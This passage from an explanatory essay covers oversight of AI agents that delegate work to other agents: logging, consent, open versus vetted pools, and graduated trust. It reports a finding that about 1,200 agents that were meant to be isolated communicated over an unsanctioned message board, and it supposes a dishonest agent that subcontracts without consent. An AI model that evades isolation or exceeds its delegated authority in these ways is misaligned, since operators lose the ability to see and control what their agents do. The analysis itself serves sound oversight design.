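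Logs can show who opened a file and when. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping one log of all exchanges between agents, recording every delegation, and denying agents write access to logs. This is feasible within one company, but a chain of partners may span several companies, each with its own log. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each partner sign a report on any agent it hires and pass the report up the chain. The company would then have to trust the translator to supervise the table reader as well as to translate.

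The company could also require the translator to ask for consent before hiring anyone, but it might never learn that a dishonest translator hadn't asked. If the company later withdraws consent, it can cancel passes but can't recall copies that have already been made.

Official work on these questions is still early. Booth and colleagues ask how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. Their paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November 2026 talk.

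### Open pools or vetted pools

An open pool offers more choice, which matters most for rare skills, and more competition, which lowers prices. Suppose translators' costs are spread evenly between $2 and $10, and the company pays the second-lowest bid. It would pay an average of $6 with three vetted translators and about $2.50 with thirty from an open pool. But if a leak would cost the company $10,000, an extra leak risk of 1 in 2,900 per job would cancel the saving of about $3.50. The assistant would need thousands of jobs to measure a risk that small, and some leaks might never be discovered.

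In a vetted pool, the operator can require owners to identify themselves, sign a contract and pass tests, and can remove agents that misbehave. The Australian Signals Directorate favours this approach in its guidance, advising organisations to deny access to any agent that isn't in a trusted registry and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. NIST's planned project won't initially cover external agents from untrusted sources, so it will offer little help with open pools.

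Vetting costs money, and it may exclude good newcomers or let an operator favour its own agents. A small pool of approved agents may also depend on one or two models, so a single flaw could affect most of the agents. Approving an agent also doesn't determine which other agents it works with. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by investigators from the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had communicated over an unsanctioned message board. Even operators may therefore not know which agents their own agents work with.

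The company can use different pools for different subtasks. The flood search reveals little and its answer fits in a table, so an agent from the open pool is a reasonable choice. Unpublished filings should go to a vetted translator, and the assistant can write the recommendation itself.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents more freedom as they earn trust, starting with low spending limits and close oversight. Access to confidential material should expand more slowly than spending limits, because the company can't cap its losses from a leak the way it can cap spending.
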